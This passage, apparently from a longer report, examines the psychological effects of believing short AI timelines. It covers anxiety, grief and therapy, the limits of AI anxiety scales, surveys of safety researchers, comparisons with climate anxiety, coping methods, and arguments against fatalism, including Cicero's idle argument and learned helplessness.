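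Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real political backlash against AI has not yet begun. Amodei has warned that within five years AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%, which would be a greater shock than any in modern American history. People who barely react to such a forecast may react very differently when they or their neighbors lose their jobs.

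## Anxiety among people who accept the forecasts

A nearer date did little to worry the people in Menon and Zhang's experiment. But when people really accept a short timeline and think it may end in disaster, the forecast can affect how they sleep, work and think about their children. Few researchers have studied such people, and most of the evidence comes from personal accounts, one small survey and comparisons with better-studied fears.

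### Worry, grief and disorder

Anxiety is harder to set aside than the kind of worry about AI that a person can report to a pollster and then forget for a month. It brings racing thoughts, tense muscles and broken sleep, and often a habit of checking for news. Grief is a response to loss, but it can begin before the loss, as it often does for relatives of a dying person. An anxious parent keeps asking whether their child will grow up, while a grieving parent feels as though they already know the child won't.

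Distress of either kind can be severe without being an illness. The manual American psychiatrists use defines generalized anxiety disorder as excessive, hard-to-control worry on most days for at least six months. The worry must also cause serious distress or interfere with daily life, and an adult must have at least three of six symptoms, which include restlessness, irritability and poor sleep.

A clinician can easily tell that hours of worry about an unanswered text message are "excessive", but it is much harder to say how much worry is appropriate for a 10% chance that everyone will die within a decade. Even so, a clinician doesn't need a view on AI to recognize that a patient has stopped sleeping or can't work.

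### Why an uncertain date is hard to live with

Psychologists use the term "intolerance of uncertainty" for a tendency to find not knowing upsetting in itself. People with more of it tend to worry more, but uncertain harm is stressful for almost everyone. In 2016 Archy de Berker and colleagues at University College London had 45 volunteers play a computer game in which they turned over rocks that might hide snakes. Each snake brought a painful electric shock to the hand. The volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a shock was about 50%, and calmer when they knew one was coming.

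Uncertain timing has a similar effect. Around 1970 the psychologist Jay Weiss gave some rats a warning tone before each electric shock and gave others the same shocks without a useful warning. The warned rats developed fewer stomach ulcers, presumably because they could relax when there was no tone.

A forecast spread over many years gives no date before which it is safe to relax. A person who knew that disaster would come on March 1, 2030, might still enjoy the summer of 2028. In the invented forecast given earlier, the milestone had a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2028. If 2027 passes without it, the chance for 2028 rises to 22% (20 ÷ 90), unless the forecaster responds by moving the dates back.

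Applying the findings about shocks to AI forecasts is speculative, since the shocks were small and soon over. Uncertainty about whether a disaster will happen also lets people hope. Almost anyone would choose a 10% chance of extinction over certain extinction, even if the 10% chance is harder to stop thinking about.

### Vertigo and a missing future

The first feeling can be excitement. Luisa Rodriguez hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems. In an episode recorded in June 2026, Rodriguez recalled feeling a "high" when first taking the risk of human extinction seriously. It felt like learning something important that few people knew, and Rodriguez found the ideas as interesting as a good science-fiction novel.

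Therapists who treat people in this line of work told Rodriguez that the high often gives way to a constant, low-level sense of emergency. Their clients watch for danger, check the news compulsively and feel that they can't stop working. Rodriguez finds even the best outcome frightening, because the world might change beyond recognition within a few years.

Other people describe vertigo. One compared living with a short timeline to crossing a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but sometimes he looks down. Another struggled with ordinary decisions because the options had become impossible to picture. This person felt that parents no longer have even a rough idea of what each stage of a child's life will look like.

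One parent who works on these problems fears above all that their young son might not live to adulthood. The parent cried after reading *AI 2027*, but had also been severely shocked to learn that a friend's spouse had an illness with a 1% chance of being fatal. The parent thought humanity's chances were worse than that, but found the danger of the illness easier to feel. How distressed people are is a poor measure of how likely they think a disaster is.

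The distress can become serious enough to need treatment. One person started counseling after their expected date for transformative AI moved about 20 years closer within a few months. They compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis with no clear prognosis and few people to share it with, and they found that antidepressants helped.

### Therapists in the autumn of 2026

After the alarm of September 2026, *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reported that therapists were seeing more people with anxieties about AI. One therapist, Mark Wilkes, called the feeling "techistential dread". Candice Thompson, who practices in Silicon Valley, said that clients' fears about AI had become a regular part of the working day and had spread to clients outside the technology industry. Thompson reported having "never seen an existential threat like this" in a whole career.

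The therapists gave no rates, so we can't tell how common the problem is or how quickly it is growing. If five of a therapist's 25 weekly clients mentioned AI, one each working day, the worry would seem widespread even though 80% of the clients had not mentioned it. Some of the five might have been anxious for years and only recently switched to worrying about AI. Counts of how many clients raised AI in the weeks before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation would be much more informative. Coleman expects the number to rise exponentially in the coming years, but a claim about growth needs figures from at least two dates.

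"AI anxiety" also covers quite different troubles. A Silicon Valley psychotherapist interviewed in *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI* (Mousicos, 2026) talked about the strain of AI's arrival in the workplace. Workers who feel this strain may have no opinion about superintelligence.

KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI, according to Thriveworks, a company that provides therapy. This is well below the shares who tell pollsters they are concerned, as one would expect if anxiety is stronger than worry. But the figure doesn't separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment, or passing unease from disabling anxiety. Thriveworks also benefits when people see their feelings about AI as something a therapist can treat.

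### What the anxiety scales measure

Researchers who want to measure AI anxiety usually reach for a questionnaire that Wang and Wang published in 2019, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale. Respondents rate 21 statements from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 21 to 147. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, gives the number of statements on each subject:

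| Part of the scale | Statements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning about AI and using it |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking over human work |
| "Sociotechnical blindness" | 4 | AI acting on its own or malfunctioning |
| "AI configuration" | 3 | Humanlike machines |

*AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* quotes a typical statement: "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious." Most people described in this section would disagree, since many use AI every day.

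The four statements about autonomy and malfunction come closest to fear of catastrophe, but they add little to the total score. Someone who gave each of those four a 7 and everything else a 1 would score 45 out of 147. Someone who instead gave a 7 to every statement about learning AI or losing a job to it, and a 1 to everything else, would score 105. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that the second person was far more anxious about AI, even if the first lay awake every night thinking about extinction.

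The name "sociotechnical blindness" also implies that the respondent has misunderstood something. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, describes this part of the scale as covering misconceptions about AI's autonomy and malfunctions. A psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, similarly defines the condition as fear and stress caused by too little understanding of AI or too little control over it. The review cites Johnson and Verdicchio, who argue that people become anxious because they imagine autonomous machines and forget the humans involved. That may describe many frightened people, but it is a strange description of an alignment researcher such as Evan Hubinger. Of the two causes in the review's definition, lack of control fits him better.

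The original scale is statistically very reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.964. Alpha approaches 1 when people answer related questions consistently. However, consistent answers about learning and jobs don't show that the scale measures anything else.

A person could score highly on the existential anxiety questionnaire in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* without ever having heard of AI, even though the paper's full title includes the question of whether this is the end of the human era. The 13 yes-or-no questions are based on the theologian Paul Tillich's account of dread and cover death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. A clinician couldn't use either questionnaire to find out how afraid someone is that AI will kill their family, or whether treatment has reduced that fear.

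### A survey of people who work on the danger

The best figures on people who take these forecasts seriously come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org. He discussed it with Rodriguez on the day his book of psychological techniques came out. His team surveyed people who work on AI safety, other extinction risks, factory farming and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

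Greenberg found that very few respondents had a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but most were struggling in less severe ways. The median respondent ticked six psychological problems on a list, 52% said such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common complaint, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's job), burnout and guilt.

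With about 80 respondents, sampling error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the true share experiencing hopelessness or depression could be anywhere from 19% to 39%, compared with the 29% who reported it. Recruitment could skew the results more, and Greenberg did not explain how his team found its respondents. People who are struggling may be more willing to answer a survey about psychological problems. If those who had considered leaving were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share who had considered it would be 29% rather than the 45% in the survey. On the other hand, the survey probably missed people who had already left because the work made them miserable.

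One commenter on the results asked a chatbot for comparable figures from early academic careers:

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of a group of Australian PhD students often had such thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs had symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% of postdocs had symptoms of a depressive disorder; 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
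| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of Berlin doctoral researchers were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51% of postdocs, because of work-related mental health |

The commenter concluded that work on catastrophic risk may not be unusually harmful. Long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs would make young researchers unhappy in any field. The explanation that they suffer because their work is so important is also flattering, which is a reason to doubt it.

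The columns are hard to compare because Greenberg's respondents ticked items on a list, while several of the academic studies used symptom questionnaires with cutoffs, which generally produce lower numbers. Another commenter objected that academia is notorious for poor mental health, so a field that does no better has a problem. This commenter also thought that AI safety was well funded and free of academia's job insecurity, which would make the subject itself a likelier cause of the distress.

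The first commenter answered that many people in AI safety are not secure at all. One estimate counted about 1,100 full-time jobs at AI safety organizations in 2025, while another projected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many of those fellowships last only a few months, after which fellows must apply for something else. A three-month place is not equivalent to a year-round job, but the numbers still make insecurity a plausible cause of the anxiety.

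The most common complaints, such as trouble switching off, could come from any demanding job. Fear of death, which 22% reported, is harder to attribute to short contracts. A better test would compare people in AI safety with similar jobs but different timelines. If those who expect transformative AI in 2028 are no more distressed than those who expect it in 2045, the forecasts are probably not the main cause.

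### Climate anxiety

Researchers know much more about distress over climate change than about distress over AI forecasts. The best-known study is a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, who questioned 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. *Hope and Fear*, a study of Californian adolescents, reports that 59% of the people in Hickman's survey said they were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said it was harming their daily lives. In the same survey, 75% found the future frightening and 39% were hesitant to have children.

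*Children's Coping in Disasters* gives a higher figure, 84%, for the share who were worried, evidently because it includes people with milder worries. The 45% is more useful for comparison with AI because it concerns effects on people's lives. But it is based on their own judgment of those effects and is not a rate of illness.

The sample also limits what the figures can show. Hickman's team used an online panel, which leaves out people who never join survey panels, whose level of worry may differ, and young people without internet access, a much larger group in Nigeria than in Finland. Because each country supplied 1,000 people, Finland counts as much in the overall average as India, which has about 250 times its population. The 59% therefore doesn't represent the world's young people or those of any one country. A 2023 survey of young American adults, also cited in *Hope and Fear*, found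 that 38% said climate feelings harmed their daily lives, so the general finding doesn't depend on one sample.

*Scoping review*, which covers work on climate anxiety in young people, notes that researchers define climate anxiety, worry, concern and distress inconsistently and with overlapping meanings. Researchers studying fear of AI could avoid some of this confusion by recording thoughts, feelings and effects on daily life separately.

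Hickman's respondents were more distressed if they thought their governments had responded badly, and the *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action* links this distress to a sense of betrayal. People who fear AI may feel something similar when a president calls the danger a hoax, or when a company admits the danger and carries on. The correlation doesn't show that governments cause the distress, because more frightened people may judge their governments more harshly.

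Anxiety about short timelines differs from climate anxiety in other ways. Most scientists agree with a teenager who fears climate change, and many classmates are worried too. Someone with a short timeline finds that experts disagree by decades and that friends may think the idea absurd, so loneliness is probably a larger part of the problem. Climate change also does its damage over generations, and people can already see some of it, whereas the AI disaster that people fear most might kill everyone suddenly.

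AI could also bring large benefits, which allows for a kind of reassurance that nobody can offer young people about climate change. The parent who feared for a young son took comfort when a friend pointed out that, averaged over all the possibilities, AI might lengthen the boy's life, because the good outcomes could include enormous advances in medicine.

### Personal pain and real danger

*Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that feelings of doom can have a different source, pain that some very intelligent people have carried since infancy, before they had words for it. In this account, the pain colors how they see the whole world, and because they can't describe it directly, they express it as a vision of catastrophe. When others agree that the vision is horrifying, it feels a little like being heard. But nobody has comforted them, so the pain returns and the visions get worse.

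The writer, Valentine, describes explaining to an organizer at a retreat around 2015 how humanity was ignoring its real problems. The organizer didn't follow all of it but noticed that Valentine was upset and offered a hug, and Valentine began to cry. Afterwards Valentine felt better, although humanity's problems hadn't changed.

Valentine calls AI a real concern but warns that a real danger can help people avoid looking at their own pain, since they can answer any question about their feelings by pointing to the danger. Valentine is unsure whether the essay's theory about infancy is true.

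One reply was that a quiet start to 2028 would be evidence that AI is taking longer to arrive, but not much evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Another was that many people with fairly short timelines expect the crucial years to be about 2032 to 2037, so they would have no reason to change their minds in 2028. The essay's condition was that life should feel much as it did in mid-2025, and after the events of 2026 that condition may not be met anyway.

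Valentine asked the critics what people would observe if emotional distress, more than evidence, were driving the talk of doom. Most of them instead said what would change their timelines. A more direct test is whether people's feelings change when their forecasts do. If the distress comes from something other than the forecasts, good news about AI should bring little lasting relief, because people will find another reason for alarm.

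Other accounts suggest that changes in the forecasts themselves affect how people feel. In the discussion under the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen after they had shortened for several years. The person who needed counseling sought it when the expected date suddenly moved closer. These look like ordinary reactions to good and bad news. But they are only two cases, and other people with the same forecasts remain cheerful, so temperament and personal history must affect how strongly people react.

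A person can therefore have both problems: someone whose childhood left them prone to dread may also be right that AI is dangerous.

### Ways of coping

Randomized trials strongly support cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, as a treatment for anxiety disorders. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on people who fear an AI catastrophe. One standard CBT exercise asks patients to list the evidence for and against a worrying thought, such as that a friend has stopped liking them. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this is unhelpful for people who have already spent years on the evidence about AI and concluded that the danger is great. KIRO 7 published tips from Thriveworks' therapists that include challenging negative thoughts, which has the same problem.

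The exercise can still help with other thoughts that accompany the forecast. A researcher may believe that a weekend off will cost lives, or may have gone from thinking "10%" to thinking "we are all going to die". Neither thought follows from the forecast. Some forms of CBT also directly treat intolerance of uncertainty. The patient leaves something small unresolved, for example by sending an email without rereading it, and learns that the discomfort passes. Someone afraid of AI could try going a day without checking for new models, and wouldn't need to settle the argument about timelines first.

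Acceptance-based therapies instead teach people to stop fighting unwelcome thoughts and feelings and to act on what they care about while the feelings are still there. Trials have generally found them about as effective as CBT for anxiety, though again the trials did not test them on this particular fear. Greenberg's version, as Rodriguez summarizes it, is to behave like a patient with a probably fatal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. He distinguishes this from resignation, because a resigned patient would stop treatment.

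Some people resist feeling better because they think fear is the right response to the facts. Rodriguez had been inclined to think that constant fear was proportionate, but when Greenberg asked about an imaginary dial that controlled how much fear a person felt, Rodriguez said they would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. Fear prepares the body for a short burst of action, and even the shortest serious timelines are much longer than that. *Consider chilling out in 2028* similarly argues that panic may help people escape a house on fire but will only exhaust them if the house is sinking slowly into quicksand.

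Many people find action calming. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety eased once they started concrete work on the problem. Rodriguez finds it helpful to think about three situations: the danger is not real, the danger is real and nobody can stop it, or the danger is real and people's efforts make a difference. Rodriguez can help only in the third, so it makes sense to plan for that one.

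Research on climate anxiety gives this some support. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports that intense anxiety can paralyze people, but that studies more often link climate anxiety with action, and that hope makes the anxiety more likely to be useful. These links don't show that action relieves anxiety. In Greenberg's own figures, nearly half of the people doing this work had thought about doing less of it or stopping, which is a reason not to treat work as a cure. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022), a collection of advice from people worried about AI, includes Anna Salamon's argument that AI is in one sense an emergency, but for most people not one where burning out would help.

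Spending time with others should help with loneliness, which 32% of Greenberg's respondents reported. One organization estimates that its own peer-led CBT groups may add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week, though this concerns output more than distress. If Valentine is even partly right, friends who meet mainly to agree on how bad things are may leave one another more frightened. Playing soccer together, as one commenter suggested, would at least give them a rest from the subject.

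Limiting news is easy to try. Greenberg thinks that people often open social media to relax and end up more alert to danger. He recommends replacing it with another way to relax, such as a walk or a call to a friend. People tend to replace it with more work, which leaves them just as tired. The evidence that limiting news helps comes mostly from personal accounts. One researcher had trouble sleeping while reading *The Precipice*, a book about human extinction, in bed, and did not see the connection until a girlfriend pointed it out. The researcher stopped, slept well again, and kept working on AI safety.

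Avoidance can go too far. *Children's Coping in Disasters* describes three ways young people cope with climate distress: they act or seek information, they avoid the subject or play it down, or they acknowledge it but find some reason for hope. The research is mostly qualitative, so it can't show which works best. Someone who reads about AI for an hour on Saturdays is probably better informed than someone who never does, and about as well informed, in the ways that matter, as someone who checks every ten minutes.

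Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than almost anyone else in this field, describes how he copes in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025). He thinks about his life as an author would. He considers going mad as the world ends a cliché, and believes a well-written, intelligent character would not make their distress worse by acting it out. He tells journalists that he copes by "having a great distaste for drama, and remembering that it's not about me".

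As the title suggests, Yudkowsky doubts that the advice will work for nearly anyone else. The researcher who couldn't sleep offered their experience as a reply to him, since people don't choose insomnia for dramatic effect. Like acceptance-based therapy, Yudkowsky's method may be more useful for deciding how to behave while afraid than for getting rid of the fear. The evidence that his method works is his own report that he has stayed sane.

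### When to seek professional help

Self-help is not enough for everyone. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* warns that conversations about AI risk can worsen existing mental health conditions, and tells readers who may be in crisis to consult a professional. It makes sense to see a doctor or therapist when anxiety or low mood lasts for more than a couple of weeks and interferes with sleep, work or relationships. Panic attacks and growing use of alcohol or drugs to stay calm are also good reasons to go.

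Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm should get help the same day, from a crisis line or the emergency services. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour. Depression makes people more hopeless and more certain, so it can contribute to despair about the future that feels like a conclusion from the evidence. Depression often responds to treatment.

Some people put off seeking help because they expect that a therapist won't understand. Ramaiz, a clinician, writes in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (2026) that researchers often spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs, and that few therapists know how fast AI is developing. Ramaiz plans to offer free online classes for licensed clinicians in January 2027 and to list those who complete them in a public directory. But a shortage of informed therapists may not be the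 main obstacle. One coach who had worked with effective altruists for nearly five years had received only about a dozen inquiries from them outside conferences.

A therapist can treat panic or insomnia without sharing a patient's AI timeline or being familiar with such forecasts. A patient who dreads having to defend the forecast can describe the symptoms first and explain AI later.

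## Fatalism and decisions about the future

Some people stop being anxious about AI by concluding that they can do nothing about it. In a forum discussion among people who feared dying within five years, one commenter argued that only a billionaire or someone of extraordinary influence could change what happens, so everyone else should make their peace with it, as people with untreatable illnesses do. The commenter thought it was crueler to have an illness that is probably fatal but might respond to treatment, because the patient has to fight it.

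The same commenter was calm about the danger that seemed beyond their control, but still anxious about a milder future in which AI takes over office jobs. That future required a decision about retraining. Becoming a nurse might help, or it might waste several years if robots could do the job soon afterwards.

### What fatalists believe

Since fatalism is a belief about what effort achieves, it can go with either a bad forecast or a good one.

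| | Effort can change the outcome | Effort makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome will probably be bad | Pessimism | Gloomy fatalism |
| The outcome will probably be good | Optimism | Hopeful fatalism |

Nate Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). But he also wrote a book and gives talks in the hope of preventing this, which a fatalist with the same forecast would have no reason to do.

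A hopeful fatalist expects AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich, and concludes that saving, studying and voting no longer matter. Elon Musk's vision of the future can encourage this conclusion. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese (2026) describes that vision as one in which machines produce so much, so cheaply, that people need far less money. Varghese replies that cheaper services matter less than what happens to a person's pay and largest bills. Even if Musk is right about the machines, people still have to decide who owns them and who gets what they make.

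Calm acceptance isn't fatalism either, since Greenberg's patient accepts the odds and keeps up the treatment.

Philosophers often use "fatalism" in a stricter sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) defines as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. Few people who feel fatalistic about AI believe that. They think they could act, for example by writing to a senator, but that it would change nothing.

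### The argument for giving up

People seldom set out the reasoning in full, but it usually goes something like this:

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon, whatever anyone does.
2. Once it arrives, the outcome is fixed.
3. Even if someone could change the outcome, I can't.
4. So there is no point in my trying.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often expressed a version of the first premise by suggesting that AI's development was unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software around the world. That is a good reason to think nobody can abolish existing AI, but a weaker reason to think nobody can delay more powerful systems, because those require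 huge numbers of specialized chips, many of them designed by Nvidia.

A better argument for the premise is based on incentives. One participant in *This is not the future* (2025), an online discussion, wrote that game theory is inevitable because more than eight billion people will respond to their incentives and any one of them has little influence over the rest. But laws and treaties change incentives. Manufacturers once had good commercial reasons to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out because they were destroying the ozone layer. School phone bans, a more modest example from ThePrint, reversed something that had looked inevitable.

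Restraining AI would be harder than restricting chlorofluorocarbons, because those had substitutes and no government expected them to win it a war. So it is reasonable to doubt that countries will agree to a permanent halt. But the first premise also rules out a delay of a year or two, and there is much less support for that claim. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it can't be used as evidence that a substantial slowdown is impossible.

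The premise is also more plausible for one company than for all of them. Each company in the race that Jacob Coxon described may be nearly right that AI will arrive on schedule without it. But AI would not arrive on schedule if the leading companies all stopped, and one reason they continue is their belief that stopping is useless.

ThePrint points out that companies also profit when people think AI is inevitable. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, though it could still be true.

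### The idle argument

The second premise resembles an ancient puzzle that Greek philosophers called the idle argument, which Cicero describes in *de Fato* (translated 1914). According to this argument, if you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to, and that fate will come about whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero observes that anyone who followed this reasoning would spend their whole life doing nothing.

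The argument can also be made without appealing to fate. Either "you will recover" is true today or it is false, and it may seem that nothing you do tomorrow can change what is already true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* describes the usual reading of Aristotle, on which he avoided the conclusion by denying that such statements about the future are true or false yet.

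The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought that every statement is true or false and that everything happens by fate, which made fatalism harder for him to answer. He replied that some things, such as our eventual death, will happen whatever we do, but that many others happen only because of something else. It makes no sense to say that Laius is fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife. If a patient is going to recover because a doctor treats them, they are fated to call the doctor too. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated".

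Cicero's example of an outcome that nothing can affect is Socrates dying on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example inapt, because the date of Socrates' death depends on what he does. People make the same mistake about AI when they infer "this will happen whatever we do" from "this will happen".

People can make the same mistake with probabilities, because a forecast of disaster usually includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments and companies make a serious effort, and that the risk of disaster is 5% if they do and 30% if they don't. The overall risk is then 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). Someone who heard only the 10% could easily miss that a serious effort cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. If enough people gave up because the 10% reassured or discouraged them,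 the forecast would no longer be right.

People may still be able to reduce a high risk. If effort lowers the risk of disaster from 90% to 85%, it prevents disaster in 5 cases out of 100 and raises the chance of survival by half, from 10% to 15%. If the risk would stay at 20% whatever anyone did, effort achieves nothing. Most people would feel more hopeful facing the 20% risk, but they have more reason to act when facing the 90% risk.

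In practice, a high estimate of risk can be some evidence that a problem is hard to solve. Someone may put the risk at 90% because they have watched many attempts at a solution fail, which is also a reason to expect the next attempt to fail. To find out how strong that evidence is, one has to ask the forecaster what the risk would be if people tried harder.

Even the bleakest serious forecasts depend on human choices. *AI 2027* has two endings, and people's decisions determine which one happens. If the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is right, the outcome depends on whether people build superhuman AI, which is a reason to try to stop them rather than give up.

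### How much one person can do

The fatalist's third premise is the strongest. Even if a billion people acting together could make AI safe, an ordinary person, such as a nurse, can't make them act.

One reply to fatalism is that even a very small influence on a very large danger can be worth having. If 100,000 people working on the problem lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would have lowered it by an average of one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to each of them saving 800 lives. If that estimate were a hundred times too high, each would still have saved the equivalent of eight lives.

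The same calculation shows why fatalism is so tempting. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in ten million adds about two minutes of expected life. Almost nobody can do much about their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, so a person who cares only about that has little reason to work on reducing the risk. The reason to do so is that it also protects everyone else.

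There are good objections to this arithmetic. The average hides large differences, since a few researchers and officials may do most of the good. Some efforts will make matters worse, for instance by provoking a backlash or helping a careless company look responsible. And many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number, because it can seem to justify almost anything. However, people still vote, even though ordinary political action faces the same objections.

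People can also learn how much influence they have by trying to use it. Furze, in *The Myth of Inevitable AI*, quotes the critic Terry Eagleton's remark that people who never resist something never learn how inevitable it was. A volunteer in Arizona who campaigns for a pause in AI development was terrified of handing out leaflets, then found that almost everyone was nice. After one meeting with the volunteer, a state representative drafted and introduced a bill on AI transparency. This is the volunteer's own account, and people are less likely to post about meetings that led nowhere. But it is ordinary for a voter to have access to a state legislator, which the forum commenter who thought only billionaires could matter had overlooked.

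A person might consider all this and still decide that their influence is too small to justify giving up a career they love. That can be a sensible tradeoff. It becomes fatalism when they treat their influence as worthless and rule out even much smaller sacrifices, such as writing a letter or making a small donation.

### Learned helplessness

In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier showed how animals can come to behave as though effort were useless. They divided dogs into three groups. The first received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel with their heads, the second received the same shocks but could not stop them, and the third received none. A day later, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box where it could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Three-quarters of the dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape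 on at least nine of ten trials, while none of the dogs that had been able to stop them failed that often.

Each group had only eight dogs, but other researchers found similar effects in other animals and in people. In 1974 Donald Hiroto exposed students to loud noise. Those who could not turn it off were later worse at escaping noise that they could have stopped by moving a lever.

Maier and Seligman originally thought the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. They changed this explanation in 2016, after research on the brain persuaded them that passivity is the default response to prolonged pain, and that the important learning happens when an animal discovers that it has control.

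These experiments don't obviously explain fatalism about AI, since very few fatalists have tried to influence AI and failed. They may have generalized from other failures, such as years of voting without seeing anything change, or simply accepted an argument. A 1978 revision of the theory by Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale distinguishes people who think nobody could succeed from people who think others could but they can't. Fatalists in the first group need evidence that the problem can be solved, while those in the second need a task they are able to do.

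The closest research on AI, *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026), draws on workshops in 2024 and 2025 with German high school students aged 15 to 18. The students repeatedly said they felt hopeless about the future and unable to affect it. Siebold and colleagues call this "AI resignation", a sense that AI is overpowering and inevitable and has closed off the future.

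Some of what the students described does resemble the experiments. They set screen time limits, then switched them off and stayed on their phones, and they usually blamed themselves rather than the design of the apps. They relied on ChatGPT for schoolwork but doubted that they were learning. "I think we're all just getting dumber," one said. A student who gave up the tools risked falling behind classmates who kept using them.

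Siebold and colleagues treat resignation as a partly rational response to a very unequal distribution of power, as did earlier research on people who had stopped trying to protect their data online. They also argue that resignation benefits technology companies, because people who feel powerless don't resist. The workshops are better evidence that students feel resigned than that companies benefit from it. They can't show how common the feeling is, and because they covered predictive technology and the stories people tell about AI, they may have encouraged students to talk in those terms. The students were also thinking about phones and homework, and a teenager who can't stop watching TikTok might still believe that governments can prevent an AI catastrophe.

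Siebold and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations, so feeling powerless doesn't necessarily keep people from acting.

### Getting used to the inevitable

Adults express similar feelings. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) identifies four attitudes in discussions of medical AI, including resignation. Resigned contributors thought market pressures and institutions would determine how hospitals used AI, whatever doctors, patients or developers wanted, and one called its adoption "inevitable as we progress as a civilization". They tended to write more about adapting to AI than about reducing its risks.

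It is hard to say how many people think this way. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, sees fatalism in a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, but none of the questions reported there measured it. The survey found that 27% thought they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, and that 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. People can grow more comfortable with a technology because they have given up on stopping it, or because they find it useful. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans whether they have control over AI in their own lives, which is closer to fatalism but not the same. Someone may be unable to avoid their bank's chatbot and still think that an international treaty would work.

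To measure fatalism, a pollster could ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is if governments do nothing and how likely it is if they make a serious effort to prevent one, because a fatalist would give the same answer to both questions.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that people come to like what they can't avoid. In a 2012 study by Kristin Laurin and colleagues, participants who read that a lower speed limit would definitely take effect were more favorable to it than people who had read nothing about legislation. Participants who read that it would probably take effect but still depended on a vote were less favorable than the people who had read nothing. Psychologists call the second response reactance, or resistance to a threatened loss of freedom. *Reactance and future narratives* argues that predictions about technology provoke it when they sound like orders.

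In later fieldwork, Laurin found that people's attitudes toward an expected change improved when it took effect. San Franciscans became more favorable to a ban on plastic water bottles once it began, although they had known for some time that it was coming. People who disliked Donald Trump rated him somewhat less negatively just after his first inauguration than just before it.

If AI works the same way, executives who call it inevitable may annoy people while a vote in Congress could still make a difference, and opposition to each new system may soften once it is in use. But people might not accept mass unemployment as readily as a speed limit, and they could not adjust to extinction after it happened.

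Research on climate change links fatalism to inaction more directly. In 2019, Adam Mayer and Keith Smith reported that in many countries, people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behavior or pay to reduce it. The same year, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found that Americans who thought it was too late to act were less supportive of climate policies and less politically active, as were those who expected God or nature to take care of the problem, a hopeful form of fatalism. But pessimists who merely doubted that humanity would do enough were more supportive and more active.

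These are correlations, and some people may adopt fatalism because it excuses them from an effort they never wanted to make. Either way, a campaigner who says "we will probably fail" is likely to get a different response from one who says "we can't succeed".

### Pensions

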